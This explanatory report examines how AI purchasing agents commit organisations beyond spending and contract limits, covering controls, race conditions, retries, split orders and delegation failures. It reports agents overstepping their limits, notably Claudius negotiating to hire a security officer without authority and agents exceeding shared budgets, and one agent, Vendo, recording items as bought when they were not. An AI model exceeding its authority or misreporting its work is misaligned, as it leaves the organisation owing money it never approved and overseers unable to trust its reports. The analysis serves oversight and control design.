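# Commitment drift: AI agents that bind organisations beyond their spending and contract limits

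## Commitments, spending limits and AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies increasingly let such agents buy things, which means giving them a payment card, a cloud account or the ability to accept a supplier's terms. A commitment is any act that obliges the organisation to pay money or do something, whether or not it has paid anything yet. Commitment drift occurs when an agent's commitments come to exceed what the organisation intended to allow.

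Suppose a small company has an agent that manages its software subscriptions, using a company card limited to $2,000 a month. The office manager asks the agent to find a customer-support tool. The agent compares a dozen, picks a good one at $1,500 a month, ticks the box to accept the terms and pays for the first month. The terms include a three-year minimum. The monthly payments stay within the card limit, but the company has committed to paying $54,000 for a tool the manager had meant to try for a few months.

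That story involves no overpayment. A commitment creates an obligation to pay, and the payment itself can come years later. A card limit caps payments, so it limits a commitment only when the seller happens to want the full price up front.

### How organisations ordinarily limit commitments

Companies had this problem long before software could buy anything, because employees can also sign agreements they shouldn't. Companies usually use several layers of controls to prevent this.

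A budget sets how much a department can spend in a year, and someone compares spending with it, typically once a month. Delegated signing limits set out who may agree to what. For example, a team leader might be allowed to approve up to $5,000, a director up to $50,000, and the finance chief anything above that. Well-drafted limits count the whole value of a contract, not just the first instalment, which would have caught the support tool. In a purchase order, the buyer tells a supplier exactly what it wants and at what price, and someone approves the order before it goes out. The finance system can then make a reservation (public accountants say "encumbrance"), which sets the full amount aside from the budget before any bill arrives. Before paying, the accounts department compares the order with the delivery record and the invoice, and holds the payment if they don't match.

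Of these controls, reservations work best when the buyer is an agent, because software can do the arithmetic as fast as the agent can order. But the purchasing system only makes a reservation if the order passes through it, and an agent that ticks a box on a vendor's website bypasses it. An employee with a company card also bypasses it, but only a few times a month, whereas an agent can do so far more often.

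Matching also works at high speed, but it checks only whether the supplier delivered and billed what the buyer ordered. The three-year contract would therefore match every month, even if nobody should have ordered it.

Signing limits and monthly reviews depend much more on people acting slowly. A signing limit is usually a rule in a document. It works because the person reading it can recognise a contract, has time to consider whether the limit applies, can ask someone if unsure, and doesn't want to be dismissed. A monthly review is adequate only if not too much can go wrong in a month. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, think organisations can extend a good deal of the older practice to agents, including narrow permissions and the rule that nobody both initiates and approves a consequential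 action. But they also say that agents act at machine speed, overload oversight designed for escalation at a human pace, and aren't deterred by the threat of dismissal.

There is commercial pressure to remove the pauses that remain. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, cites a June 2026 survey by the review platform G2 in which 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs Amazon's marketplace for business software, told her that "the most important thing right now in this climate is speed". He has a point, since waiting three months for a tool is a real drawback, but someone spends part of that time reading the contract.

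### What lets an agent commit its organisation

A language model on its own only produces text. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus two layers of software: a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and a scaffold, which supplies the tools and services. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. Without a checkpoint, an agent that hits an obstacle tries another route. If the free version of a tool is too limited, the agent may well switch to the paid version.

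The power to commit comes from whatever the organisation has connected to that loop:

- Tools. A function that issues purchase orders is the obvious one, but an email account can be enough, since suppliers take orders by email.
- Credentials. A login to a vendor's site often leads to an account with a card already on file, where a bigger plan is one click away.
- Stored cards and digital wallets.
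- Cloud permissions. Permission to create a server is permission to run up a bill, even though administrators tend to think of it as a technical setting.
- Online terms. Any agent that can operate a browser can tick "I agree".

The last seems to me the hardest to fence off, because no particular permission corresponds to it.

It also helps to specify which step between browsing and buying counts as a commitment. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which tests shopping agents, ranks their actions (recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase) and counts an agent as committing from "cart" upwards. That is too early for deciding what an organisation owes, because adding items to a cart creates no obligation. The difference is small in practice, because 97% of the commits in the paper's main run were checkouts or purchases. The paper's larger point is that how well a product suits the buyer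 and how far the agent may go without asking are separate quantities, and a high value for one does not imply a high value for the other. In the invented case, for example, the support tool was an excellent fit, but that did not give the agent permission to commit the organisation to it.

### Purchasing agents in late 2026

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale, and the resulting supplier contracts are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's briefing for manufacturers, describes agents that place purchase orders, adjust safety stock and choose carriers, often with little or no human approval. The first failure it lists is an agent that mistakes duplicated demand data for real demand and orders far too much stock.

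For software, Amazon's marketplace is the clearest example. In November 2026 it began letting companies give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases are referred to a person. Shao reports Yanchyshyn's example of an agent that is building a website, picks an outside sign-in service, starts a free trial and perhaps pays for a month. That commitment is modest, and Yanchyshyn says explicitly that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. At the end of the month, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that agents can buy selected products and charge them to the customer's existing Amazon cloud bill, subject to the finance team's existing budgets and controls. How much protection this gives depends on whether those budgets stop a purchase or only report it.

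Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta expects small, high-volume purchases to become fully autonomous and deals of seven figures or more to keep a person in the loop. The forecast seems reasonable, but it sorts purchases by size, and the size visible at the time of purchase can be misleading, as it was with the support contract that appeared to cost $1,500.

Some new products keep a person involved. GrubMarket's agent for food distributors, announced on 10 November, only drafts purchase orders, and staff can review each draft before creating the order, as EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* explains. Meanwhile, sellers are processing orders faster. At Unilever, five agents now read, check and enter emailed and paper orders in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds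 With AI Agents* (2026). A clerk who spends 15 minutes on an order has some chance of ringing the customer if it looks strange. Agents can check for strange orders too, but buyers now have less time to notice their own mistakes and withdraw an order.

General-purpose assistants can leave an organisation with agents that are able to accept terms on websites, even if it never decided to deploy a purchasing agent. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In eligible workspaces on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, they have been on by default since 18 November unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your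 dot*.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November for individual subscribers in the United States, puts a real check on payments. It lets a dot pay without seeing the card details, and the user reviews the items, total and card before approving each purchase with something like a fingerprint. This is much better than giving the dot a card number. But it only checks the payment, so the user would catch a minimum term only if it appeared among the items or in the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI also expects users to hand over purchases entirely in time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. It is not obvious that any of these limits would catch a minimum term either.

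Since 2 December a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. The user approves the login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the vendor already has a card on file, an upgrade there may not involve the wallet. Some sellers, however, refuse agents altogether, including Amazon's own shop and United Airlines, according to Constantin.

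### A measure of commitment drift

Commitment drift can be put as a sum of money:

D = max(0, P + O − L)

P is what the organisation has paid, O is what it still owes and cannot cancel free of charge, and L is the intended limit, the most the organisation meant the agent to commit. All three must cover the same task or period. The "max" sets the score to zero when an agent stays under its limit, so the agent earns no credit to set against the next purchase.

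Suppose the office manager would have accepted up to $6,000 for trying out the support tool, so L = $6,000. The table tracks the three-year contract, and then the same tool on a monthly plan that the company can cancel at any time without a fee.

| Situation | P | O | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year contract, after the first payment | $1,500 | $52,500 | $48,000 |
| Three-year contract, after twelve payments | $18,000 | $36,000 | $48,000 |
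| Same, company then leaves for a $9,000 fee | $27,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| Monthly plan, after the first payment | $1,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Monthly plan, after twelve payments | $18,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

With the long contract, all the drift occurs when the agent ticks the box. Each later payment moves $1,500 from O to P, so the company learns nothing new from watching the card statements. A right to leave for a fee does not lower O until somebody uses it. With the monthly plan, drift starts at zero and grows only because nobody cancels, and the card statements would have been enough to detect it.

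D measures how far the agent went beyond what anyone had meant to allow. It does not measure loss, because the company may still get $54,000 of use out of its support tool.

L is the awkward term, because the limit an organisation intends can differ from the one somebody has recorded in the software, card or account. Sometimes the difference is a simple mistake, as in an example from Reid and colleagues where a buyer enters $20,000 but means $10,000. More often, I suspect, the system has no field for what the organisation meant. The card in the invented case had a field for dollars per month but none for the length of a contract. Its recorded limit would have allowed $72,000 over three years, so by that standard the agent was well within its limit. Sometimes nobody had a figure in mind, and people will reconstruct L afterwards, when they have good reason to remember it as low.

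*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) isolates this gap by simulating an agent at a fictional 38-person Hong Kong wealth manager and varying only whether the firm's constraints are written into the agent's configuration. It concludes that deployment practice, not model capability, determines whether the agent complies. The agent looked up portfolios and sent emails but bought nothing, so the result applies to purchasing only by analogy, though a close one.

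A measure in money also misses some commitments, such as exclusivity. A free data service whose terms forbid the company to use a competitor gives P = 0, O = 0 and D = 0. An indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if a claim arises, adds nothing to O on the day the agent accepts it, but could later cost more than everything else put together. A long contract can also stay within the limit if its total is small, as ten years at $50 a month does with a $6,000 limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build such systems, describes a relevant case in which a supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract beyond the procurement agent's threshold. The software stops the deal and sends the terms and the supplier evidence to the procurement director. A company therefore needs a list of terms the agent may not accept, in addition to D.

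### Related terms

"Commitment drift" is not an established term. The nearest equivalent is probably the "unsanctioned transaction" of Reid and colleagues, in which an agent agrees a deal with another organisation without authorisation from its principal (the party it acts for). UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, uses the phrase "unexpected actions". *AI Agents and the Law* (August 2025) uses "undesired transactions" and the "errant agent problem", and judged that practices at the time appeared robust against them. That judgement came more than a year before OpenAI launched Dots and Amazon opened its software marketplace to purchases by agents.

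Other papers describe a wider pattern that includes overspending. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes capable agents that, while trying to do a good job, exceed their authorisation through steps that each seem reasonable. It sorts the drift by what expands: the data the agent reads, the tools it uses, the people or things it affects, or the time over which it keeps acting. It does not include money as a category. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes "overextension of delegated authority", where permission that a user gave for one purpose gradually stretches to cover others.

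*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) already uses "commitment drift" to mean an agent abandoning its own plan during a long game. In this report, the term means an agent binding an organisation beyond its limits, as with the support contract, which the company has to honour.

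## How permitted purchases add up to an unauthorised total

Organisations that let agents buy things usually run software that approves or refuses each purchase. Even if every decision is correct, the organisation can end up owing far more than it intended, because the software checks one purchase at a time, while the intended limit usually covers a whole project, month or contract.

### What happens in an authorisation check

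Suppose a company has given a project $10,000 and caps each purchase at $2,000. An agent working on the project wants a software licence that costs $1,200. A typical check runs like this:

1. Request. The agent submits the seller, the item and the price.
2. Lookup. The checking software finds the recorded limit, which here is the $2,000 cap. If the company keeps a running balance, the software looks that up too.
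3. Decision. The software compares the price with the limit, then approves the purchase, refuses it or refers it to a person.
4. Commitment. The agent places the order, and the company now owes $1,200.
5. Update. The software subtracts $1,200 from the balance, which leaves $8,800.

Some companies only tell the agent its budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider a user who gives an agent a credit card number and asks it to book a flight within a budget. Whether the agent stays within that budget then depends on how reliably the model follows instructions. They would prefer a booking service to store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit, because they think limits written in ordinary language are too ambiguous to rely on alone.

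That is good advice, but it does not prevent the five failures below. In each, conventional software enforces the recorded limit exactly, and the total is still unauthorised.

### Accumulation

An agent makes eight purchases of $2,000 each. Each purchase is permitted because it doesn't exceed the $2,000 per-purchase cap, but together they commit the company to $16,000, a commitment drift of $6,000 over its $10,000 budget.

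With a per-purchase cap of c, n purchases can cost up to n × c. A $2,000 cap therefore keeps the first five purchases within a $10,000 budget, but any further purchase can take the total over it.

An agent can also exceed its spending limit by splitting an order. If the purchasing software rejects a $7,500 equipment order, the agent might place four orders of $1,875. Auditors look for this pattern in human purchasing, where it often means someone is avoiding an approval. An agent could split an order without intending to avoid approval, since trying a smaller order is an obvious next step after a rejection.

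A cap of $2,000 per calendar month also lets an agent spend $4,000 in two days, such as 31 March and 1 April, because the cap resets between them. Companies often set a separate limit for each way of paying, so an agent with $2,000 on a card, $5,000 on a marketplace account and $5,000 in purchase orders can spend $12,000 without reaching the $10,000 mark on any of them.

A running balance can prevent this if it covers all the tasks that serve one goal. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that spending on a task cannot exceed the task's budget B if the software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step, however many agents share the task and however often they retry. The proof covers only one task, so if somebody splits a goal into n tasks, each with a new budget of B, the total can reach n × B. With $3,000 per task, an office move split into six tasks can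 cost $18,000.

The paper treats this as an attack and proposes another budget, set above the level of individual tasks, to cover everything done for the same person or organisation. But the same problem can arise without an attacker, because planning agents routinely split goals into tasks.

### Simultaneous agents

Four agents share a budget with $3,000 left. Within the same few seconds, each sees a balance of $3,000 and receives approval for a $2,500 purchase. Together they spend $10,000, which is $7,000 over budget. If they had bought one at a time, the first purchase would have left $500 and the software would have rejected the other three.

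Programmers call this a race condition. It happens because there is a gap between looking up the balance and updating it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a preflight check from a reservation. A preflight check rejects anything too large for the remaining budget but sets no money aside, while a reservation does set it aside. With only a preflight check, any number of purchases can be approved against the same $3,000.

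*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the race with three agents that called a paid language model under a shared cap. The cap was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. In all 30 trials, the three agents passed the check before the program had recorded any spending, so together they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

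Khan then changed the program so that only one agent could check at a time, and so that it set aside an estimated 31 units before each call. The program never overspent in another 30 trials, but it admitted only one of the three agents, because two estimates came to 62 units, which was over the limit. Two actual calls would have used 46 units, well within the limit. Companies that reserve money based on cautious estimates will probably refuse some purchases they could have afforded.

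The delay between a purchase and its appearance in the balance can last days. If a company calculates its balance from card statements, and purchases take three days to appear, agents that buy on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all rely on the same balance.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested whether showing agents a live count would keep them within a shared limit. Each team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) had an allowance of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams used between 57 and 72. Showing teams the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four out of five still exceeded the allowance. When the software blocked the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20 and got about as much done.

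The experiment had only five runs per condition, and its budget was in commands, not dollars. Still, the result is evidence against controls that only show agents a dashboard, because these agents exceeded the budget even though they could see the correct total.

### Repeated orders

An agent with a $2,000 budget orders a laptop for $1,800. The seller accepts the order, but the confirmation doesn't arrive in time. From the buyer's side, this looks the same as a failed order, so the software releases the money it had set aside and the agent tries again.

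| Event | Balance in the buyer's software | Actually owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the order | $2,000 | $0 |
| Agent sends the first order; software sets aside $1,800 | $200 | $0 |
| Seller accepts, but no confirmation arrives; software releases the money | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Agent sends the second order; seller accepts and confirms | $200 | $3,600 |

The company has bought two laptops and is $1,600 over budget, while its software shows $200 to spare. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this sequence and locates the error in the third row, where the software should keep the money set aside while the outcome is uncertain. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the maximum when it cannot establish what happened. The paper adds that a failure in the company's own accounting cannot undo an order that has already taken effect outside the company.

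Keeping the money set aside would have stopped the second laptop order only because the budget was so tight. With $10,000 available, the order would have passed and the company would still have had one more laptop than it needed.

The usual protection against duplicate orders is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The buyer's software creates a unique label, such as a long random number, for each intended purchase and sends it with every attempt. The seller's system stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the system returns the original result instead of creating a new order. Three attempts to buy one laptop therefore produce one order, and a buyer who wants a second laptop sends a request with a new label.

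Keys work well between conventional programs, as long as the seller supports them. Agents complicate matters in a few ways:

- If the language model composes each request from scratch, the second attempt may carry a new key, so the seller treats it as a new order. The surrounding software should create the key and hold on to it.
- An agent that buys by clicking through a website generally has no key to send.
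- An agent may give up on a slow seller and buy the same laptop elsewhere. The two sellers have no common record in which a key could reveal the duplicate.

Retries are a common theme in public reports of agents overspending. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and kept 110 reports, including some feature requests. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports. Most of these concern repeated calls to paid models, where each attempt costs a little. Because Khan searched for such problems, the collection cannot show how frequent they are. Duplicated cloud deployments were also part of the DN42 incident, which fits under metered services.

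### Contract length

A subscription costs $900 a month and the company's cap is $1,000 a month. The software compares the two figures and approves the purchase. The subscription has a minimum term of 36 months, so the company has committed to paying $32,400.

As with the support tool, the request had no field for the minimum term.

The cap may even cause missed payments later. Suppose the seller raises the price by 7% a year, as the terms allow. The monthly payment rises to $963 in the second year and about $1,030 in the third, which brings the three-year total to roughly $34,700. In the third year the card starts declining the payments because they exceed the $1,000 cap. The company still owes the money and may owe late fees as well.

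Long contracts make accumulation worse. If the $1,000 cap applies to each subscription separately, an agent could take out a new three-year contract at $900 per month every month, and the software would approve each one because $900 is under the cap. After a year the company would have twelve contracts, costing $10,800 a month, and total commitments of $388,800.

Heng ran into a similar mismatch by accident. In an early version of the team experiment, teams were limited to 20 commands, but the software meant to protect the budget counted entries in an internal ledger instead. The protection made no difference, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands.

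### Stale and mistaken limits

The recorded limit can also be wrong because somebody entered the wrong figure or because the limit has since changed. Both happen in the hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues in the previous section.

A company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and deploys it in an online marketplace, where it negotiates with several suppliers, each with its own selling agent. Server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the person responsible at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the identity and access management system, which records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only at the start. It agrees on quantity, price and delivery with a seller and closes the deal for more than $10,000.

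The overshoot could be up to $10,000. Because the deal is with another organisation, the company cannot reverse it by correcting its own records, and its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should have asked for confirmation before the final commitment, and that the marketplace could offer a cooling-off period.

A second lookup would have worked in this story only because the negotiation was slow enough for someone to notice and correct the error. If the agents had finished in an afternoon, before anyone noticed, every check would have returned the same $20,000 limit. Rechecking protects against an outdated limit, but someone who knows what the company intended has to review the purchase to catch a mistaken one.

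Some experimental evidence suggests that agents don't recheck information unprompted. In a simulated telecoms help desk, Heng changed a fact in the carrier's records after the agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. The software checked whether each action complied with policy when the agent took it. In all ten episodes, the agent acted on the old information without rechecking it, and every action passed. The benchmark's scoring didn't penalise this either. The errors disappeared when the software also recorded what the agent had read and refused actions based on outdated information. The experiment shows what happens when information goes stale, but because Heng planted the changes, it doesn't measure how often that happens.

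A purchasing agent's limit can go stale, and so can the other information it relies on. For example, the agent may base an order partly on a quotation it read five steps earlier.

Sometimes the rules change as well as the numbers. Heng simulated 200 projects with shared purchasing budgets, with no language model involved. At first, a purchase needed ordinary approval and enough money. Later, hazardous goods needed special approval, and later still, larger purchases needed a vendor with clearance. A checker that kept applying the original rules made 3,961 wrong approvals in 40,000 checks. A checker that applied the new rules using only the original information made no wrong approvals, but it blocked 2,618 permitted purchases because it couldn't establish facts such as whether a vendor had clearance.

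The hardest case is a change that never reaches any system. In another of Heng's examples, an instruction cuts a budget from $10,000 to $5,000, but no agent's records include the change. The records all still show $10,000, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy.

### Authorisation as a local filter

In *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain these failures in general terms. They divide a payment into four stages: discovery, in which an agent finds something to pay for and draws up a payment request; authorisation; execution; and accounting. They argue that authorisation is a "local validity filter", which checks that each transaction satisfies the rules at the time but does not ensure that a series of transactions matches what the user intended. An agent can therefore exceed the intended limit by repeating, splitting or timing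 transactions, even though each one is valid. Several agents can also divide the spending among themselves so that each stays within its own rules.

The account fits accumulation and split orders very well. It also helps explain duplicates. According to the survey, agents may retry when payment signals are slow or inconsistent, and each retry can be a valid payment on its own.

The survey overstates the case when it says that existing authorisation policies do not capture cumulative spending, because its own classification includes policies with cumulative spending limits. Such a limit would stop the agent that made eight $2,000 purchases at the fifth purchase, if it covered every way the agent could pay. So part of the problem is that companies use weaker checks than they could.

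A cumulative limit does not stop an agent from spending money after the reason for spending it has gone. Suppose a company gives an agent $10,000 to prepare for a trade fair, and the organisers cancel the fair when the agent has spent $3,000. The agent then spends another $6,000 on banners and hotel rooms. It stays within its cumulative limit, but the company no longer wants it to spend anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that users typically grant this kind of authority in advance, and that nobody then reconsiders the purpose as the payments go out.

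The survey covers blockchain systems, whereas most companies pay by card, invoice or cloud bill. The difference probably matters little for this argument, because approving those payments individually is also normal. It matters more for the remedies, since a company paying by card can sometimes dispute a charge.

### Authority passed between agents

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and may pass on some authority to spend. Mistakes in passing on that authority can increase the total budget or remove its conditions.

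The simplest way for an agent to enlarge its budget is to give the same budget to several sub-agents. For example, an agent told to spend no more than $5,000 might start three sub-agents and pass that instruction to each. Together the three can spend $15,000, and each can show that it stayed within its limit.

Dividing the budget among agents keeps their separate purchases from adding up to an unauthorised total. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that all the agents together consume no more than the whole system's budget. It suggests holding back a reserve of perhaps 10–15% and dividing the rest equally or according to how complex each task looks. With a $5,000 budget and a 10% reserve, an equal split would give each of three sub-agents $1,500. One may then run out while another has money to spare, so the paper proposes returning unspent money to a common pool when agents finish.

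Even when a budget is divided among agents, errors in the code can raise the total. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts whatever a sub-agent receives from the parent's allowance, so that they cannot both spend it. But an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $5,000 could hand over minus $1,000 and end up with $6,000. The developers fixed this in the next version, along with a fault that let agents keep running after their dollar budget was exhausted. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* identifies a similar risk in returning unspent money. If two reports of $1,000 left over refer to the same $1,000, counting both adds $1,000 that nobody authorised.

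When one agent passes instructions to another, conditions are easier to lose than amounts. Suppose a manager tells the first agent "up to $1,000 a month, monthly plans only, and ask me before sharing customer data". That agent summarises the job for a second agent as "find a suitable tool and subscribe, maximum $1,000 a month". It keeps the amount, which is short and obviously important, but omits the other two conditions. The second agent can then accept a three-year term without breaking the instructions it received.

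South and colleagues propose a more formal way to pass on authority, using a delegation token, which is a digital permission signed by the user. The token can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A language model could translate the user's plain-language limits into structured rules for the user to review. A token is much more reliable than a summary in a message, but it still contains only the conditions that somebody put into it.

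An agent can also gain authority that nobody gave it by asking an agent with that authority to act for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, a research agent with no power to buy anything asks the purchasing agent for a $1,900 dataset. The purchasing agent treats the request as legitimate and places the order because $1,900 is under its own cap, without checking whether anyone with authority wanted the dataset. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are particularly prone to this, because developers generally do not train the models to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend narrowing permissions at each handover and confirming at each consequential action that the organisation has authorised it.

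Withdrawing authority raises the same difficulty. If a manager stops the supervising agent, its sub-agents may keep using their allowances unless the software passes the stop signal down to them. Reid and colleagues add that a change in permissions during a long task should interrupt the agents already at work. Otherwise every agent in a chain can, like the server buyer, end up relying on a limit it looked up days ago.

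Outside agents extend the chain beyond the company's own software. Zhang and colleagues note that a delegated task can carry payment obligations, and they leave the problem of keeping such chains consistent to future work. Suppose a company's agent hires an outside research agent for $800, on terms that pass data costs on to the client. The outside agent buys a $3,000 dataset and bills the company $3,800, although the company's software had approved only an $800 purchase.

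## Why agents agree to more than they were meant to

An agent's own decisions can commit an organisation to too much even when the checking software works perfectly. If a manager asks an agent to furnish a new office for at most $5,000 and the agent signs a $9,000 order, it has broken a stated limit. If the manager had said only "furnish the new office", while expecting to pay about $5,000, the agent would have broken no instruction, but the company would still owe about $4,000 more than it intended. Both cases are commitment drift. If the agent instead pays $4,800 for desks that another shop sells for $3,000, the company has made a poor bargain, but this is not commitment drift because the manager was willing to spend that much.

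Stories about agents wasting money tend to mix these cases up. Many of the best-known ones come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, some simulated and some with real money and customers. Many of the failures in those businesses were just bad shopkeeping.

### Instructions that leave out the limit

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a small café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of nearly everything except making the coffee. According to *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), Mona's basic instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if needed. Mona set up contracts for electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. The instructions set no limit on the length of a contract or the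 size of an order.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when its AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits.

As far as the published accounts show, none of these orders broke a stated limit. The orders are commitment drift only to the extent that Andon Labs would have refused them if Mona had asked. The sums were small, and the total stayed within the budget. By mid-May the café had less than $5,000 left of its original $21,000 or more, but one-time setup costs explain much of the spending.

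A new human manager would also have to guess how many napkins to buy, but would look around the café first. A language model guesses from what cafés usually buy, which includes eggs, gloves and first-aid kits. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so the guess may also depend on how the request is phrased. Two managers who mean the same thing could get very different orders if one writes "Get what we need" and the other writes "Get what we need this week".

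Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, has even more freedom. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, handed it to Luna and told the agent to do whatever it wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also received $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported "large unnecessary orders". These included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

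Luna's larger commitments were to the two full-time workers it hired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Hiring them was within Luna's remit, but it left the company with two salaries to pay.

Luna, an AI agent, can refer questions to a "Board". According to *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the agent's name, it does so when tools break, when it lacks a capability or when it faces strategic uncertainty, and most decisions happen without human input. An order for too many candles is unlikely to reach the Board under that rule, because the tools work and Luna refers the order only if it registers uncertainty about it. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, which makes uncertainty a weak trigger for asking permission.

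Anthropic and Andon Labs had tried somewhat tighter instructions in 2025, in the first phase of Project Vend. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison quotes part of its prompt in *Project Vend*. According to the prompt, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Storage could hold about 30 of each product, and Claudius was not to order "excessively" more than that.

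The quoted passage sets a limit on money and a loose limit on quantity, but no minimum selling price. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other staff began ordering them too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost. According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius had permission to buy stock and set prices, but it made poor decisions about both.

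### Putting the task before the cost

Sometimes an agent has enough information to see that an action is expensive or outside its role, but takes it anyway because it completes the task. Reid and colleagues explain that developers improve agents partly by rewarding results that software can verify, such as code that works. A program can easily verify that an order arrived, but usually not that the organisation would have been happy with the price. This training may therefore favour finishing the task over saving money, though none of the experiments below tested that explanation directly.

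Before a business conference in early June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters send requests to an agent called Vendo, which had to buy essentials for attendees. Dozens of requests arrived at once. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

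Lichtenberg gives no budget or total cost, so it is unclear whether Vendo exceeded a limit. But in a late rush, an agent has the least opportunity to compare prices and the most reason to pay extra for delivery. The oversized servers in the DN42 incident, which involved metered services, may reflect a similar preference for getting the job done.

Project Vend's second phase produced a clearer case of overreach. It used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius as chief executive. Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that when an employee said they had seen people take items without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. It offered $10, well below California's minimum wage.

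Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed off and replied that the job would need the CEO's approval anyway. So the agent could state the rule when challenged, but had started negotiating without applying it. If the person offered the job had accepted and nobody had objected, the result would have been commitment drift, because Anthropic never meant the shop to employ people. Anthropic had withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would check with a human before buying anything, but Claudius could still offer someone a job in a chat message.

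### Limits lost during long tasks

An agent that works for weeks produces more text than fits in its model's context window, the maximum the model can process at once. The harness drops older text, summarises it or moves it into notes, and anything left out of the current window doesn't influence the next decision.

Suppose a manager tells an agent in January to spend no more than $3,000 on packaging this year. By May, a summary without the limit has replaced the January messages. It reads "packaging supplier: BoxCo, reorder when low". The agent orders $1,500 of boxes whenever the stock runs down, and the third order takes it over the limit. It would make the same mistake if it kept the limit but lost the record of its orders, because it would treat every order as the first of the year.

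Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that Mona's ordering problems probably arise in this way. Once earlier orders leave the context window, she said, the agent "completely forgets" them. Luna also forgot a rule. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written itself and that people had to remind it. An agent could easily forget a purchasing limit that a manager mentioned once, months earlier.

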